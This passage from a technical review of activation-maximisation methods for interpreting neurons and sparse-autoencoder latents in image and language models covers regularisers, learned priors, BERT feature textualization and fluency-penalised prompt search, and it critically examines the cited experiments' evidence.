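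The choice of code also affects the composition. Generators that inverted CaffeNet's third or fifth layer produced repeated fragments, while those that inverted the sixth produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an entry in an early layer describes only a small patch, so the search adjusts each patch without tracking whether the picture contains one robin or four. The scattered pieces of bell pepper had left it unclear whether the classifier's output units had learned the overall shape of objects. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that they had, but the shape might also have come from the generator.

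### Testing whether the generator invents the picture

To find out, Nguyen and colleagues changed what the classifier learned and kept the generator the same. They trained three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered copies. The first classifier's copies had the swapped colours described earlier, the second's were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order, and the third's were blurred. Units trained on cut-up photographs produced cut-up objects, and units trained on blurred ones produced washed-out objects, while ordinary units in the same classifiers often produced whole, sharp ones. The two kinds of unit shared a network and a generator, so the difference must come from what they had learned.

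This is good evidence that the generator, G, does not make every image whole or sharp. But the evidence consists of pictures, and it covers only departures from normal photographs that G can produce. Even for a unit that responded to fine static, the optimised input would still be an image that G can produce.

For some classes, the optimised images showed blobs of fur or part of a bus instead of a complete object. For five of these classes, Nguyen and colleagues moved the photographs with a complete, typical view into new classes and retrained the classifier. The new units produced complete objects, such as a school bus with its wheels and windows. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs showed a complete, typical view, compared with 31% for table lamps, which produced complete objects without this change. But this share doesn't fully explain the difference, because cups produced incomplete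 images at 18% and joysticks often produced complete ones at 19%.

The generator also worked, though unevenly, for networks not used in its training. It produced good pictures for an AlexNet that recognises 205 kinds of scene, and less sharp ones for a modified network that classifies human actions in video. Among ImageNet classifiers, the pictures were best for CaffeNet itself and tended to be worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. Yet ResNet had the right label among its top five predictions 93.3% of the time, and GoogLeNet 88.9%. Someone comparing the pictures might wrongly conclude that ResNet had learned less about objects. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the generator suits networks built like CaffeNet, or that gradients pass less well through deeper networks.

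For hidden units, the generator method's pictures often agreed with those from multifaceted visualisation and had more realistic colours. But the method produced poor images of both human and animal faces, so a viewer could underestimate how specifically a unit responds to faces.

Nguyen and colleagues searched for pictures that would make a captioning model output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and they got branches without birds. The generator is unlikely to be the cause, because it draws birds well when the target unit is a bird class. They also erased the bird from a real photograph, and the captioning model's output still included one, so the synthetic pictures had exposed a real fault in that model.

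### Range and moment penalties in a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski also search over a code, but their units belong to the part of Stable Diffusion that removes noise from the code over many time steps. The decoder only converts the finished code into a picture for people to inspect, so it does not constrain the search the way Nguyen and colleagues' generator did. The search can therefore find a code that excites the unit but is unlike those the decoder was trained to handle. Including the decoder would have made the search about ten times slower and added more checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

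They use penalties to keep the code close to normal instead. For a code z with H rows and W columns, these are

R_TV = (1/HW) Σ ( |z_i+1,j − z_ij| + |z_i,j+1 − z_ij| )

R_range = mean( max(0, |z| − 3)² )

R_moment = |mean(z)| + |√var(z) − 1|.

Total variation still makes sense here because neighbouring values in the code describe neighbouring parts of the picture. The range penalty limits extreme values. The moment penalty reflects the usual scaling of these codes, which gives them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three 20 × 20 codes show why one penalty cannot replace the others:

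| Code | Total variation | Range | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Checkerboard of −1 and 1 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Zeros, with one 2 × 4 block of 5s and one of −5s | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0 |

The moment penalty also differs from an L2 penalty in that it does not pull the code towards zero. When the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, the squares of N values add up to N, so the penalty favours codes with norm √N. It does not depend on how the values are arranged, so random static satisfies it almost perfectly. It can also penalise a legitimate picture. The code for a clear sky, for example, probably varies little, so the penalty would add texture.

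Even with these penalties, the search needed a starting image from Stable Diffusion and an early stop to prevent noise. At the higher learning rates, running it for 1,000 or 2,000 steps instead of 100 brought back high-frequency artefacts. The starting image and the early stop are therefore regularisers too, although neither appears in the formulas.

Latent 14 shows how hard it is to tell what a penalty contributes. With weak regularisation, its picture was a muddy, crowd-like texture, but stronger random shifts, rotations and changes of scale turned it into cables. A moment penalty of 0.5 had the same effect, as did a range penalty of 0.5 in some runs. Szokalski and Modrzejewski think the regularisers helped the search escape a poor local maximum. They don't report activations for the two pictures, so the cables might excite the latent more or might only incur a smaller penalty. The cables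 more likely come from the latent than from the regularisers, because they also appear in the dataset images that excite it, and none of the regularisers has an obvious connection with cables.

The result for latent 10 is less reassuring, because raising the range penalty from 1 to 5 replaced a colourful abstract pattern with a reddish-brown mass in the centre. The choice of penalty weight could therefore change how a viewer interprets this unit.

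### Raw channels and sparse autoencoder latents

The pictures of latents were clearer and more consistent than those of raw channels. Raw channel 1214 produced butterfly-like shapes at one time step, but at two others it produced noise that changed with the random seed. One latent produced diagonal strokes at every time step tested. The dataset images that activate it share no object or texture, only a diagonal composition, which is easy to miss when looking through them. Other latents produced roses and waterfall foam.

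Szokalski and Modrzejewski call the raw channels' optima adversarial because their activations are far above normal. Channel 1214, for example, reached 11.7, while its normal range is 2.5 to 3.5. But the diagonal latent exceeded its normal maximum by a similar factor, and they count that activation as evidence for their interpretation, so high activation alone cannot support both conclusions.

Zhou and colleagues made a more even comparison, using the same sampling method for 100 random neurons and 100 random latents in DINOv3, a network that computes representations of images. The latents came from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, rated how clearly four pictures for each unit showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Latents averaged 2.90 and neurons 2.24, and 74% of latents passed a threshold of 2.5, compared with 28%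 of neurons. This supports the claim that latents are easier to visualise, although the rater was a single language model.

### The KL-minimal principle

Zhou and colleagues developed that method because they object to hand-designed regularisers and to showing a single optimum, which may not resemble the images that typically excite the unit. They propose describing how the unit would change the whole distribution of natural images.

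Let p be the distribution of natural images and q the distribution from which the explanatory images will come. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log q(x) − log p(x) ],

where E_q is the average over images drawn from q. It is zero when the distributions are equal and large when q favours images that are rare under p. The KL-minimal principle is to choose, among all distributions with an average activation of at least m, the one with the smallest divergence from p. The solution is

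q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is set so that the average activation reaches m. Each image keeps its natural frequency, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its activation.

For one latent, moderate activations went with green, court-like surfaces, and high activations with tennis balls. Suppose that 9% of photographs show a court without a visible ball and have an activation of 2, that 1% show a ball and have an activation of 5, and that the rest have an activation of zero. The principle gives these mixtures:

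| β | Other photographs | Court | Ball | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 19.3% | 9.6% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 48.7% | 2.87 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 97.4% | 4.91 |

Activation maximisation would show only the ball. At β = 1 the sample also includes courts, so a viewer learns more about the latent. But nearly a third of the images don't activate the latent at all, because the target applies only to the average activation.

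The alternative is a hard constraint that admits only images whose activation is above a threshold, which resembles picking maximally activating examples. Zhou and colleagues prove that, at the same average activation, the hard constraint never gives a smaller divergence from the natural distribution p than their soft one. They also tested both on points in a plane, with four clusters as p. At the highest target, the probabilities that q and p gave to any set of points differed by at most 0.62 under the hard constraint and 0.51 under the soft one.

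### EnergyDPS and its results

EnergyDPS (energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling) draws images from approximately this distribution. It uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as p and begins with pure noise. Each step has three parts:

1. The diffusion model predicts the finished image x̂₀ from the current noisy image x_i.
2. An ordinary denoising step produces a slightly cleaner image, x′_i−1.
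3. The sampler adds the unit's gradient: x_i−1 = x′_i−1 + ζ_i β ∇a(x̂₀), where ζ_i is a step size.

The denoising step takes the place of the regulariser, and β acts like 1/λ. Zhou and colleagues prove that a guided diffusion process can sample from q exactly, but only with a correction for the noisy intermediate images, and this correction is generally impossible to compute. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of the predicted image, and switches the guidance off whenever the activation passes a cap. Its samples therefore come from a distribution close to q, but how close is unclear.

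They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which adjusts the text prompt of an image generator until its pictures excite the unit. The test used 100 random latents that activate strongly, and the average activations were similar, between 15 and 17. Four people and two language models saw four images per latent and method, without the method's name, and rated how clearly they showed a shared concept:

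| Method | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Every rater gave EnergyDPS the highest average score, but its lead over MACO ranged from 0.13 to 2.55 points among the human raters. Zhou and colleagues highlight human averages of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, which match the averages for the first three people only. With all four people included, the averages are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

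The ratings measure readability, since nobody checked the concepts against the network. They still provide some evidence of faithfulness, because a concept that appears in all four separate samples for one latent, but not in the samples for other latents, probably comes from that latent.

### Where the bias goes

A learned prior removes the specific distortions of hand-designed penalties, such as the excessive smoothness of total variation, but it biases the results towards images that are common in the generator's training data. In the formula for q, an image with p(x) = 0 can never appear, however strongly it excites the unit. At β = 1, a kind of image that is a thousand times rarer than another needs an activation 6.9 higher to appear equally often. In the tennis example, doubling the share of courts in the training data would raise their share of the sample from 22% to 37% without any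 change to the network. VITAL depends similarly on its reference photographs, but a learned prior depends on the generator's entire training set.

The unit still has a large influence on the images the diffusion model generates. For a latent that seems to detect heart shapes, images generated without guidance had an average activation of 0.001. Zhou and colleagues measured the distance between sets of images. Two unguided sets differed by 0.32, while guided sets with average activations of 6, 10 and 16 differed from an unguided one by 30, 49 and 65.

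But images that produce similar activations can still differ in content. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a term that rewarded similarity to a text description of a shark. The images' content changed greatly as they came to match the description, while the latent's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Zhou and colleagues use this result to argue against adding outside objectives to the search. Their argument also applies to their own prior, because log p(x) is another term added to the activation, and a different generator could change the content just as the shark description did.

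Zhou and colleagues tried one other generator, trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. Its images scored lower than the ImageNet generator's on two automatic measures of image quality (0.48 against 0.58, and 6.74 against 6.78), which they take as a sign that a narrow prior can distort explanations. However, the face generator still scored higher than MACO (0.42 and 4.49), even though latents in the same layer appear to respond to things like mesh, candles and tennis balls. The two measures therefore reflect photographic quality and cannot detect this kind of bias.

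Comparing what the two generators produce for the same latent would be a more direct check, since anything that appears with both is likely to come from the network. Zhou and colleagues report only the quality scores for the face generator. They acknowledge that an explanation depends on the chosen prior, and that a prior based on natural images may hide unnatural patterns a network relies on.

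## Pulling optimised vectors towards real words in BERT

Optimised text is harder to inspect than an optimised image, which a person can look at even if it shows only noise. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the embedding of each token (a word or piece of a word) has 768 numbers. An optimised embedding rarely matches that of any token, so a person can't read it as text. A researcher can look up the word with the most similar embedding, and can also add a similarity term that pulls the vector towards words during the search.

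Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how far optimised vectors are from real words when no penalty term pulls them closer. BERT is much older and smaller than today's language models, so the figures may not carry over to them.

### How feature textualization works

The method, feature textualization, has five steps:

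1. Choose a neuron, or a group of neurons, to maximise.
2. Choose how many vectors to optimise. Baeumel and colleagues used one, which takes the place of a single word.
3. Build an input from BERT's start marker, the chosen number of random vectors, and its end marker.
4. Run the input through BERT, keeping the weights and the two markers frozen.
5. Move the random vectors along the gradient of the activation.

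The search repeats the last two steps 5,000 times.

BERT looks up a token's embedding by multiplying a table M, which has one row for each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary, by a list x that has a 1 for that token and 0 everywhere else. Feature textualization optimises x instead of adjusting the embedding's 768 numbers directly. It lets the entries of x take any value, so the input could be 2.5 times "horse" minus 1.3 times "the". Baeumel and colleagues chose this level because BERT adds position information afterwards, and they wanted the search to affect only the part that represents the word.

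If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding, a step of size η on x changes the embedding by ηMᵀMg. The search therefore moves fastest in directions along which BERT's word embeddings have large components. As with Fourier coordinates for images, this changes the path of the search but not the set of optima, provided the rows of M span all 768 dimensions.

### Results for single neurons

Baeumel and colleagues sampled 77 neurons from each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in total. For comparison, they also tried every token in the vocabulary on each neuron and kept the one that activated it most.

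| Average over 924 neurons | Optimised vector | Best single word |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |
| Length of the vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The best word reached only 3% of the activation that the optimised vector did. The difference in length is too small to explain this.

A similarity of 0.124 is very low. In BERT's embedding space, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch", 0.33 to "pillows" and 0.15 to "unit", and about half the vocabulary has a similarity to "sofa" of between 0.1 and 0.2. If 30,522 words pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to any given vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.15 to it. Real embeddings are not spread so evenly, which probably lowers the expected similarity a little, but the optimised vectors seem no closer to words than random vectors.

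The look-up still returns a word, as it would for any vector. For one neuron in the first layer, the three nearest words were "triple", "slightest" and "serie". For one in the last layer, they were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". "Contradictory" and "conflicting" have similar embeddings, so a vector that lands near one by chance will often be near the other, and their appearing together may not be meaningful. *Language Model Features* uses a different look-up for Llama, Meta's family of language models. It scores every token by multiplying the optimised vector by the pseudoinverse of the embedding table, then keeps the highest-scoring token. This look-up also returns a token for any vector.

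For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words. The results do rule out a neuron whose activation measures only closeness to one word, because that word would then produce nearly the full activation.

But part of the gap between 42.5 and 1.28 would appear for almost any neuron. If a neuron were linear, with weights in a random direction, the best word would produce only about 15% of the activation produced by the best vector of the same length. A large gap is also compatible with a neuron that responds to only one word. A neuron with an activation of 1.28 for "horse" and zero for every other token would reliably detect "horse", even if some vector that BERT never receives in normal use drove it to 42.5. To check for such neurons, we would need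 to compare the best word's activation with those of the rest of the vocabulary, but Baeumel and colleagues report only the best word.

### Groups of neurons chosen with a word

Baeumel and colleagues then asked how many neurons it takes to encode a word. They chose 100 target words, gave each one to BERT on its own, and picked the k neurons that responded most strongly. In the version that worked best, they first divided each neuron's activation by the highest activation any word produced in it. They then searched for a vector that maximised the average activation of these k neurons.

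The last column of the table gives the similarity that the same procedure would produce with 9,216 linear neurons whose weights point in random directions. It is not from their experiments.

| Neurons in the group | Similarity to the target word | Target word is the nearest | Target word is among the nearest 20 | Activation relative to the target word's | Similarity with random linear neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
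| 10 | 0.008 | 0% | 2% | 8.3 times | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.085 | 48% | 63% | 2.8 times | 0.69 |
| 250 | 0.207 | 67% | 75% | 1.9 times | 0.80 |
| 450 | 0.266 | 65% | 68% | 1.7 times | 0.85 |

With 250 neurons, the search led back to the target word in 67% of cases. For "crowd", the nearest words were "crowd", "crowds", "audience" and "audiences", though this is a hand-picked example. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons.

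They admit that choosing each group by its response to the target word may seem circular, and the random neurons show how serious the problem is. No group of these neurons was built to encode any word. But the 250 that respond most to a word have an average component of about 0.083 along its embedding, because that is how they were chosen. Their other components point in all directions and mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.063. The best input for the group therefore has a similarity to the word of

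0.083 / √(0.083² + 0.063²) ≈ 0.80.

The similarity also rises with group size, as it does in BERT, because more of the other components cancel. BERT's values are lower, presumably because its neurons do not respond linearly to the input. So neither the 67% nor the improvement with larger groups shows that BERT stores words in groups of this size. Running the procedure on a copy of BERT with random weights would give a fairer baseline, like the control Cadena and colleagues used for their diversity term. Baeumel and colleagues report no such control.

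The experiment shows that a search through BERT's layers can find a word when the objective already targets it. Baeumel and colleagues conjecture that when the method failed completely, the group of neurons did not encode the word. But the successful groups were chosen in the same way, so the search may have failed instead. The difference between 67% at 250 neurons and 65% at 450 is two words out of 100, too few to suggest that 450 neurons are too many.

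### What a similarity term does

None of these experiments used a regulariser. Baeumel and colleagues recommend developing regularisers that pull optimised vectors towards the region where word embeddings lie. They say that in initial trials these terms made the vectors more similar to words and so easier to interpret, but they give no formula or figures. They planned further experiments, but no follow-up with figures appears to have been published.

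A small example shows why higher similarity would not be enough. Suppose a unit has activation w·x, and e is the embedding of some word. Both w and e have length 1 and are perpendicular, so the word itself gives an activation of zero. The search maximises

w·x + μ e·x

over vectors x of length 1, where μ is the weight of the similarity term. Because x has length 1, e·x is its cosine similarity to the word. The objective equals (w + μe)·x, which is largest when x points in the same direction as w + μe:

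x* = (w + μe) / √(1 + μ²).

The activation is then 1/√(1 + μ²) and the similarity is μ/√(1 + μ²).

| μ | Activation | Similarity to the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

At μ = 1, the similarity has risen from 0 to 0.71, slightly more than that between "sofa" and "couch", although the unit does not respond to the word. Even at μ = 0.33, the similarity is 0.31, which only about 100 of BERT's words reach with "sofa", and the activation has fallen by only 5%. All of the activation comes from the w part of the vector, which does not affect the look-up. Any other word perpendicular to w would give the same numbers, so a high similarity after such a search is no evidence that the unit is related to the word.

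The loss of activation is more informative. If w and e have a cosine similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, the search can reach a similarity of 0.71 to the word while keeping an activation of 0.97. Pulling the vector towards a candidate word and then towards many unrelated words would show whether the candidate causes an unusually small loss. A simpler check would be to replace the vector with the word itself and measure the activation again.

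A penalty term could also pull the vector towards whichever word is nearest, so that the researcher would not have to choose a target word. But the word nearest to an unregularised vector was almost never the one that activated the neuron most, so a search that starts near such a vector would probably end at the wrong word.

*Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature* points out that a regulariser that keeps an optimised image close to another starting image produces adversarial examples. In one such example, a network classified a school bus as an ostrich, though the image still looked like a school bus. A vector that resembles "sofa" but excites a unit unrelated to sofas is also an adversarial example.

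### The same effect in trained models

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found this in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They optimised a sequence of vectors that made the frozen model classify an input text when placed with it. They also penalised the squared distance between the vectors and the embeddings of an unrelated target text, with a penalty weight of 0.01. The 62 target texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large collection. To read the optimised vectors, they replaced each one with its nearest word, then measured how closely the result matched the target text by word overlap.

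| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty | Word overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Types of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One set of vectors classified news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although its text read as an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. Another set rated film reviews, although its text read as a line of computer code.

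Khashabi and colleagues also tried target texts that correctly described the task. The average relative accuracy loss was about 1.5%, the same as for unrelated texts. So the readable text was no guide to what the vectors did, and pulling the vectors towards a true description was no easier than pulling them towards a false one. The researchers explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and that a deep network can respond very differently to small differences in its input.

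Optimising several vectors gave them more freedom than Baeumel and colleagues had with a single vector. With only four vectors, the overlap with the target text fell below 60%. However, their vectors also had to work for a whole set of test sentences, whereas a search on one neuron only has to activate that neuron. It is therefore unclear how much activation a single vector in BERT would lose if a similarity term made it resemble an unrelated word. The problem also occurs outside text models. *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* optimised 4,800 embeddings for three models that work with images and text, and found working solutions very close to unrelated words in all three.

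A similarity term can also interfere with the main objective. In *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026) optimised two vectors, e and m, so that a frozen Llama model with about a billion parameters would reproduce a whole text in one pass. They added the penalty 1 − cos(e, t), where t is an embedding of the text from a different model. With a weight of 0.02, the Llama model still reproduced most of the text, but the final similarity was close to zero. With a weight of 0.5, the similarity rose and the reproduction became much worse. The task was text reconstruction rather than activation maximisation, and because t came from another model's embedding space, there was no reason to expect it to be meaningful to the Llama model.

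Bondarenko and colleagues had more success with a penalty that only required the similarities among the optimised vectors to match those among the texts' embeddings, in batches of six texts. This brought the two sets of similarities closer together without harming the reproduction. The penalty is much easier to satisfy than a fixed target, because six vectors have only 15 pairs and can all rotate together without changing their similarities. For the same reason, satisfying it is only weak evidence of what each vector means.

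### Forcing the input to be real words

The alternative to pulling vectors towards real words is a hard constraint that only real words can satisfy. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, applied one to a small model trained on image captions. Half of the model predicts the next word of a caption, and the other half predicts what the image looks like. When they optimised embeddings without this constraint, the average similarity to the nearest word was 0.24, higher than in BERT but still low.

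To force the search towards words, they begin with a probability for each word, q, and feed the network a weighted mixture of word embeddings. The weights are

p = softmax[(log q + g) / τ],

where g is random noise (from the Gumbel distribution) and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Take three words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and leave out the noise. At τ = 1, the weights are the same as the probabilities. At τ = 0.5, they are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at τ = 0.1, the first word has a weight of 0.999. The network therefore begins with a blend and ends with a single word at each position. The noise makes the search try different words, each as often as its probability suggests.

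Poerner and colleagues compared this forced search with three searches that did not force a choice, one of which optimised unrestricted word weights, as feature textualization later did. They turned every result into real words before measuring the activation. The forced search beat the highest-activating phrase in the training captions, but the other three did not. For one neuron, the best caption phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.4. The forced search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64.5 (the misspelling is in the model's vocabulary). For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best caption phrase mentioned only horses, while the optimised one included horses and motorbikes. The motorbikes were a feature that the top real example had missed, like the flowers that Yosinski and colleagues found with optimised images.

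The method was unreliable on BERT when Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried it in *What does BERT dream of?* They started from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that activated the neuron most, but the search often ended with a lower activation than it started with. In one case, the best word for one position was "hands", but it received a very low weight while the search was still blending words. By the end, the only options left were three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron.

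Bäuerle and Wexler also found a neuron that responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words with the most similar embeddings. This is another problem for a similarity term, because even a real word close to "for" may not activate the neuron as strongly.

Forcing each vector to be a real word has one clear advantage over pulling it towards one. In the example with w and e, a search restricted to real words would have scored e at zero and tried another word, whereas the similarity term gave a high score to a blend of the two. The forced words may still not form a sentence, so later methods add fluency penalties.

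### Are the unregularised vectors faithful?

Baeumel and colleagues describe their unregularised vectors as "maximally faithful interpretations of neurons". They criticise Poerner and colleagues for imposing the strongest possible bias, since forcing the input to consist of real words rules out finding an optimum that lies between words or far from them. On this view, if words reach 3% of the possible activation, an interpretation based on them misses most of what the neuron encodes.

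Baeumel and colleagues also concede that the vectors may be adversarial inputs, and that the search may have found local maxima in a part of the space that nobody can interpret. If so, the vectors are no more faithful than the noise that CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper. They may also not be the strongest possible inputs, since gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. The paper does not report whether different random starts lead to the same vector, which would be a useful first test.

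A constraint is easier to justify here than in images. A smoothness penalty on images may exclude patterns that a network does encounter, but every token in BERT's text input comes from the same list of 30,522, so restricting a single position to that list excludes nothing the model would receive. One-word inputs don't require a search, because a computer can try every token, as Baeumel and colleagues did. The 1.28 from that test is probably better evidence about the neuron's normal behaviour than the 42.5.

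Vectors between words still matter in some settings, such as the use of Khashabi and colleagues' optimised prompts, which may drive neurons to levels that no word can reach. The best single word is also an incomplete answer, because BERT's input is normally sentences, and a neuron may respond to a combination that no word produces alone. Five positions allow about 2.6 × 10²² combinations, too many to try one by one, so optimisation is still useful for longer text. Recent methods such as *ADAPT* (2026) search for whole prompts instead of single vectors.

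## Fluency penalties when the input is text

A search restricted to real words can still return a string that nobody would write, like the list of pizza words that Poerner and colleagues found. A fluency penalty lowers the score of such strings according to how improbable they are under a language model. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) added one to a search over whole prompts (the texts given to a language model) in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*. They named the method Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, or EPO, and tried it on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters.

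### Changing one token at a time

Tokens are discrete, so gradient ascent cannot adjust them in small steps as it does pixel values. It can adjust embeddings this way, but the optimised embeddings seldom correspond to real words, so EPO uses real tokens throughout and changes one at a time.

Pythia has about 50,000 tokens, so a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it in one position. Running all of them through the network at every step would take too long, so EPO uses the gradient to make a shortlist. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ changes the objective by about

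g·(e′ − e).

Yosinski and colleagues used the same linear approximation to estimate what each pixel contributes. EPO shortlists the 512 most promising tokens for each position, draws 32 changes at random from the shortlists, and runs the changed prompts through the network to get their actual scores.

The approximation is less reliable for tokens than for pixels, because swapping a token is a large step. *ADAPT*, a paper from February 2026, reports that the highest-ranked tokens on a shortlist of 1,024 were not much more likely to raise the activation than the others, although they produced a disproportionate share of the largest gains. These searches also get stuck at prompts that no single change improves. Two-token words are a particular problem under a fluency penalty, because changing either token alone usually produces a non-word.

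### The cross-entropy penalty

For a prompt t with n tokens, EPO maximises

f(t) − (λ/n) Σ_i (−log p_i),

where f(t) is the unit's activation and p_i is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. The sum divided by n is the prompt's mean cross-entropy. A token with a probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.6 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1 in a million adds 13.8. Some results use perplexity instead, which is e raised to the mean cross-entropy. In the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, 12-token stretches have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore regard prompts below 6 as within the normal range.

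Like an image generator, this penalty is a learned prior, proportional to the language model's probability for the text raised to the power λ/n. With n = 12 and λ = 1 the prior is quite weak: a text that is a million times less probable than another under the language model is only about three times less probable under the prior. The model that measures fluency can differ from the one under study if both use the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models gave prompts that people could understand more easily, so readability depends partly on which model supplies the penalty.

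Under this formula, the penalty removes improbable tokens that add too little to the activation to offset their cross-entropy. Suppose a 12-token prompt contains an odd token with a cross-entropy of 12, and a more natural token in its place would have a cross-entropy of 3. At λ = 1, the swap reduces the penalty by 9/12 = 0.75, if the later tokens remain equally probable. The natural token therefore gives a higher objective unless the odd one adds at least 0.75 more to the activation. An L1 penalty erases weak pixels in much the same way, but here a plausible token replaces the odd one, and a reader may mistake it for part of what the unit detects.

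### A population along the frontier

Activations differ in scale from unit to unit, so a λ that gives readable text for one unit may give gibberish for another. EPO therefore uses eight values of λ at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one prompt for each. At each step it makes 32 changed copies of every prompt, then picks the best of all 256 for each λ, so a change made to one λ's prompt can spread to the others.

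Two of the prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for one neuron in layer 10 show how the ranking depends on λ:

| | Fluent prompt | Broken prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example |
| Activation | 7.34 | 10.13 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 3.48 | 7.68 |
| Score at λ = 0.1 | 6.99 | 9.36 |
| Score at λ = 0.5 | 5.60 | 6.29 |
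| Score at λ = 1 | 3.86 | 2.45 |

The fluent prompt scores higher than the broken one only when λ exceeds 0.66, so neither is better on both activation and fluency. The prompts that no other prompt beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier, and the researcher can choose among them after the search instead of fixing λ beforehand.

A weighted sum can miss some of these prompts. One prompt, ending in the misspelling "For exampl,", had a cross-entropy of 6.85 and gave an activation of 8.06 on the same neuron. It activates the neuron more than the fluent prompt and is more probable than the broken one, but at every λ it scores lower than at least one of them. If EPO compared only these three, it would discard this prompt, even though it shows that the neuron still activates on misspelled text. Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times for this neuron, which gave such prompts more chances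 to be kept.

The frontier can also help show which parts of a prompt come from the unit and which from the penalty. For a neuron in layer 12, the most fluent prompt was "KESTON has not escaped entirely un", with a perplexity of 57 and an activation of 4.61. The least fluent was "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", with a perplexity of 14,559 and an activation of 6.78. All seven prompts on the frontier contained "not", "escaped", "entirely" and "un", which suggests that the neuron responds to the beginning of a phrase like "not escaped entirely unscathed".

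But prompts from one run are often descendants of the same prompt, so they may share words that have little effect on the neuron. EPO makes this more likely because it discards all but one prompt every 30 steps to escape dead ends. A more direct check is to replace the tokens one at a time and measure the activation again, which Thompson and colleagues did with 32 alternatives for each position. For a neuron in layer 2, the tokens that mattered were near the end of the prompt, so the fluent text before them probably came mostly from the penalty.

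### Comparing optimised prompts with real text

For the layer-10 neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared the results of their 60 runs with the 64 most activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is normal for real text, the optimised prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. They also contained combinations that a dataset would rarely include, such as "ie for example", and the misspelling "exmaple". These show that several versions of the phrase can add to one another.

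The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the search only once might have missed the pattern. Below an activation of 5, the neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts. Optimised prompts activated another neuron, in layer 3, more strongly than any real example did, but these prompts mixed list numbers, words like "modules" and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron detects.

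They also maximised 50 random directions in each of seven layers and compared the results with 100 million tokens of the Pile. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO's prompts reached higher activations than the dataset text. When they counted only optimised prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the dataset text reached slightly higher activations. Much of EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from unusual text, which a strong fluency penalty would exclude. Fluent text is also no evidence of a meaningful unit, since EPO found it for random directions.

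### Fluent prompts for sparse autoencoder latents

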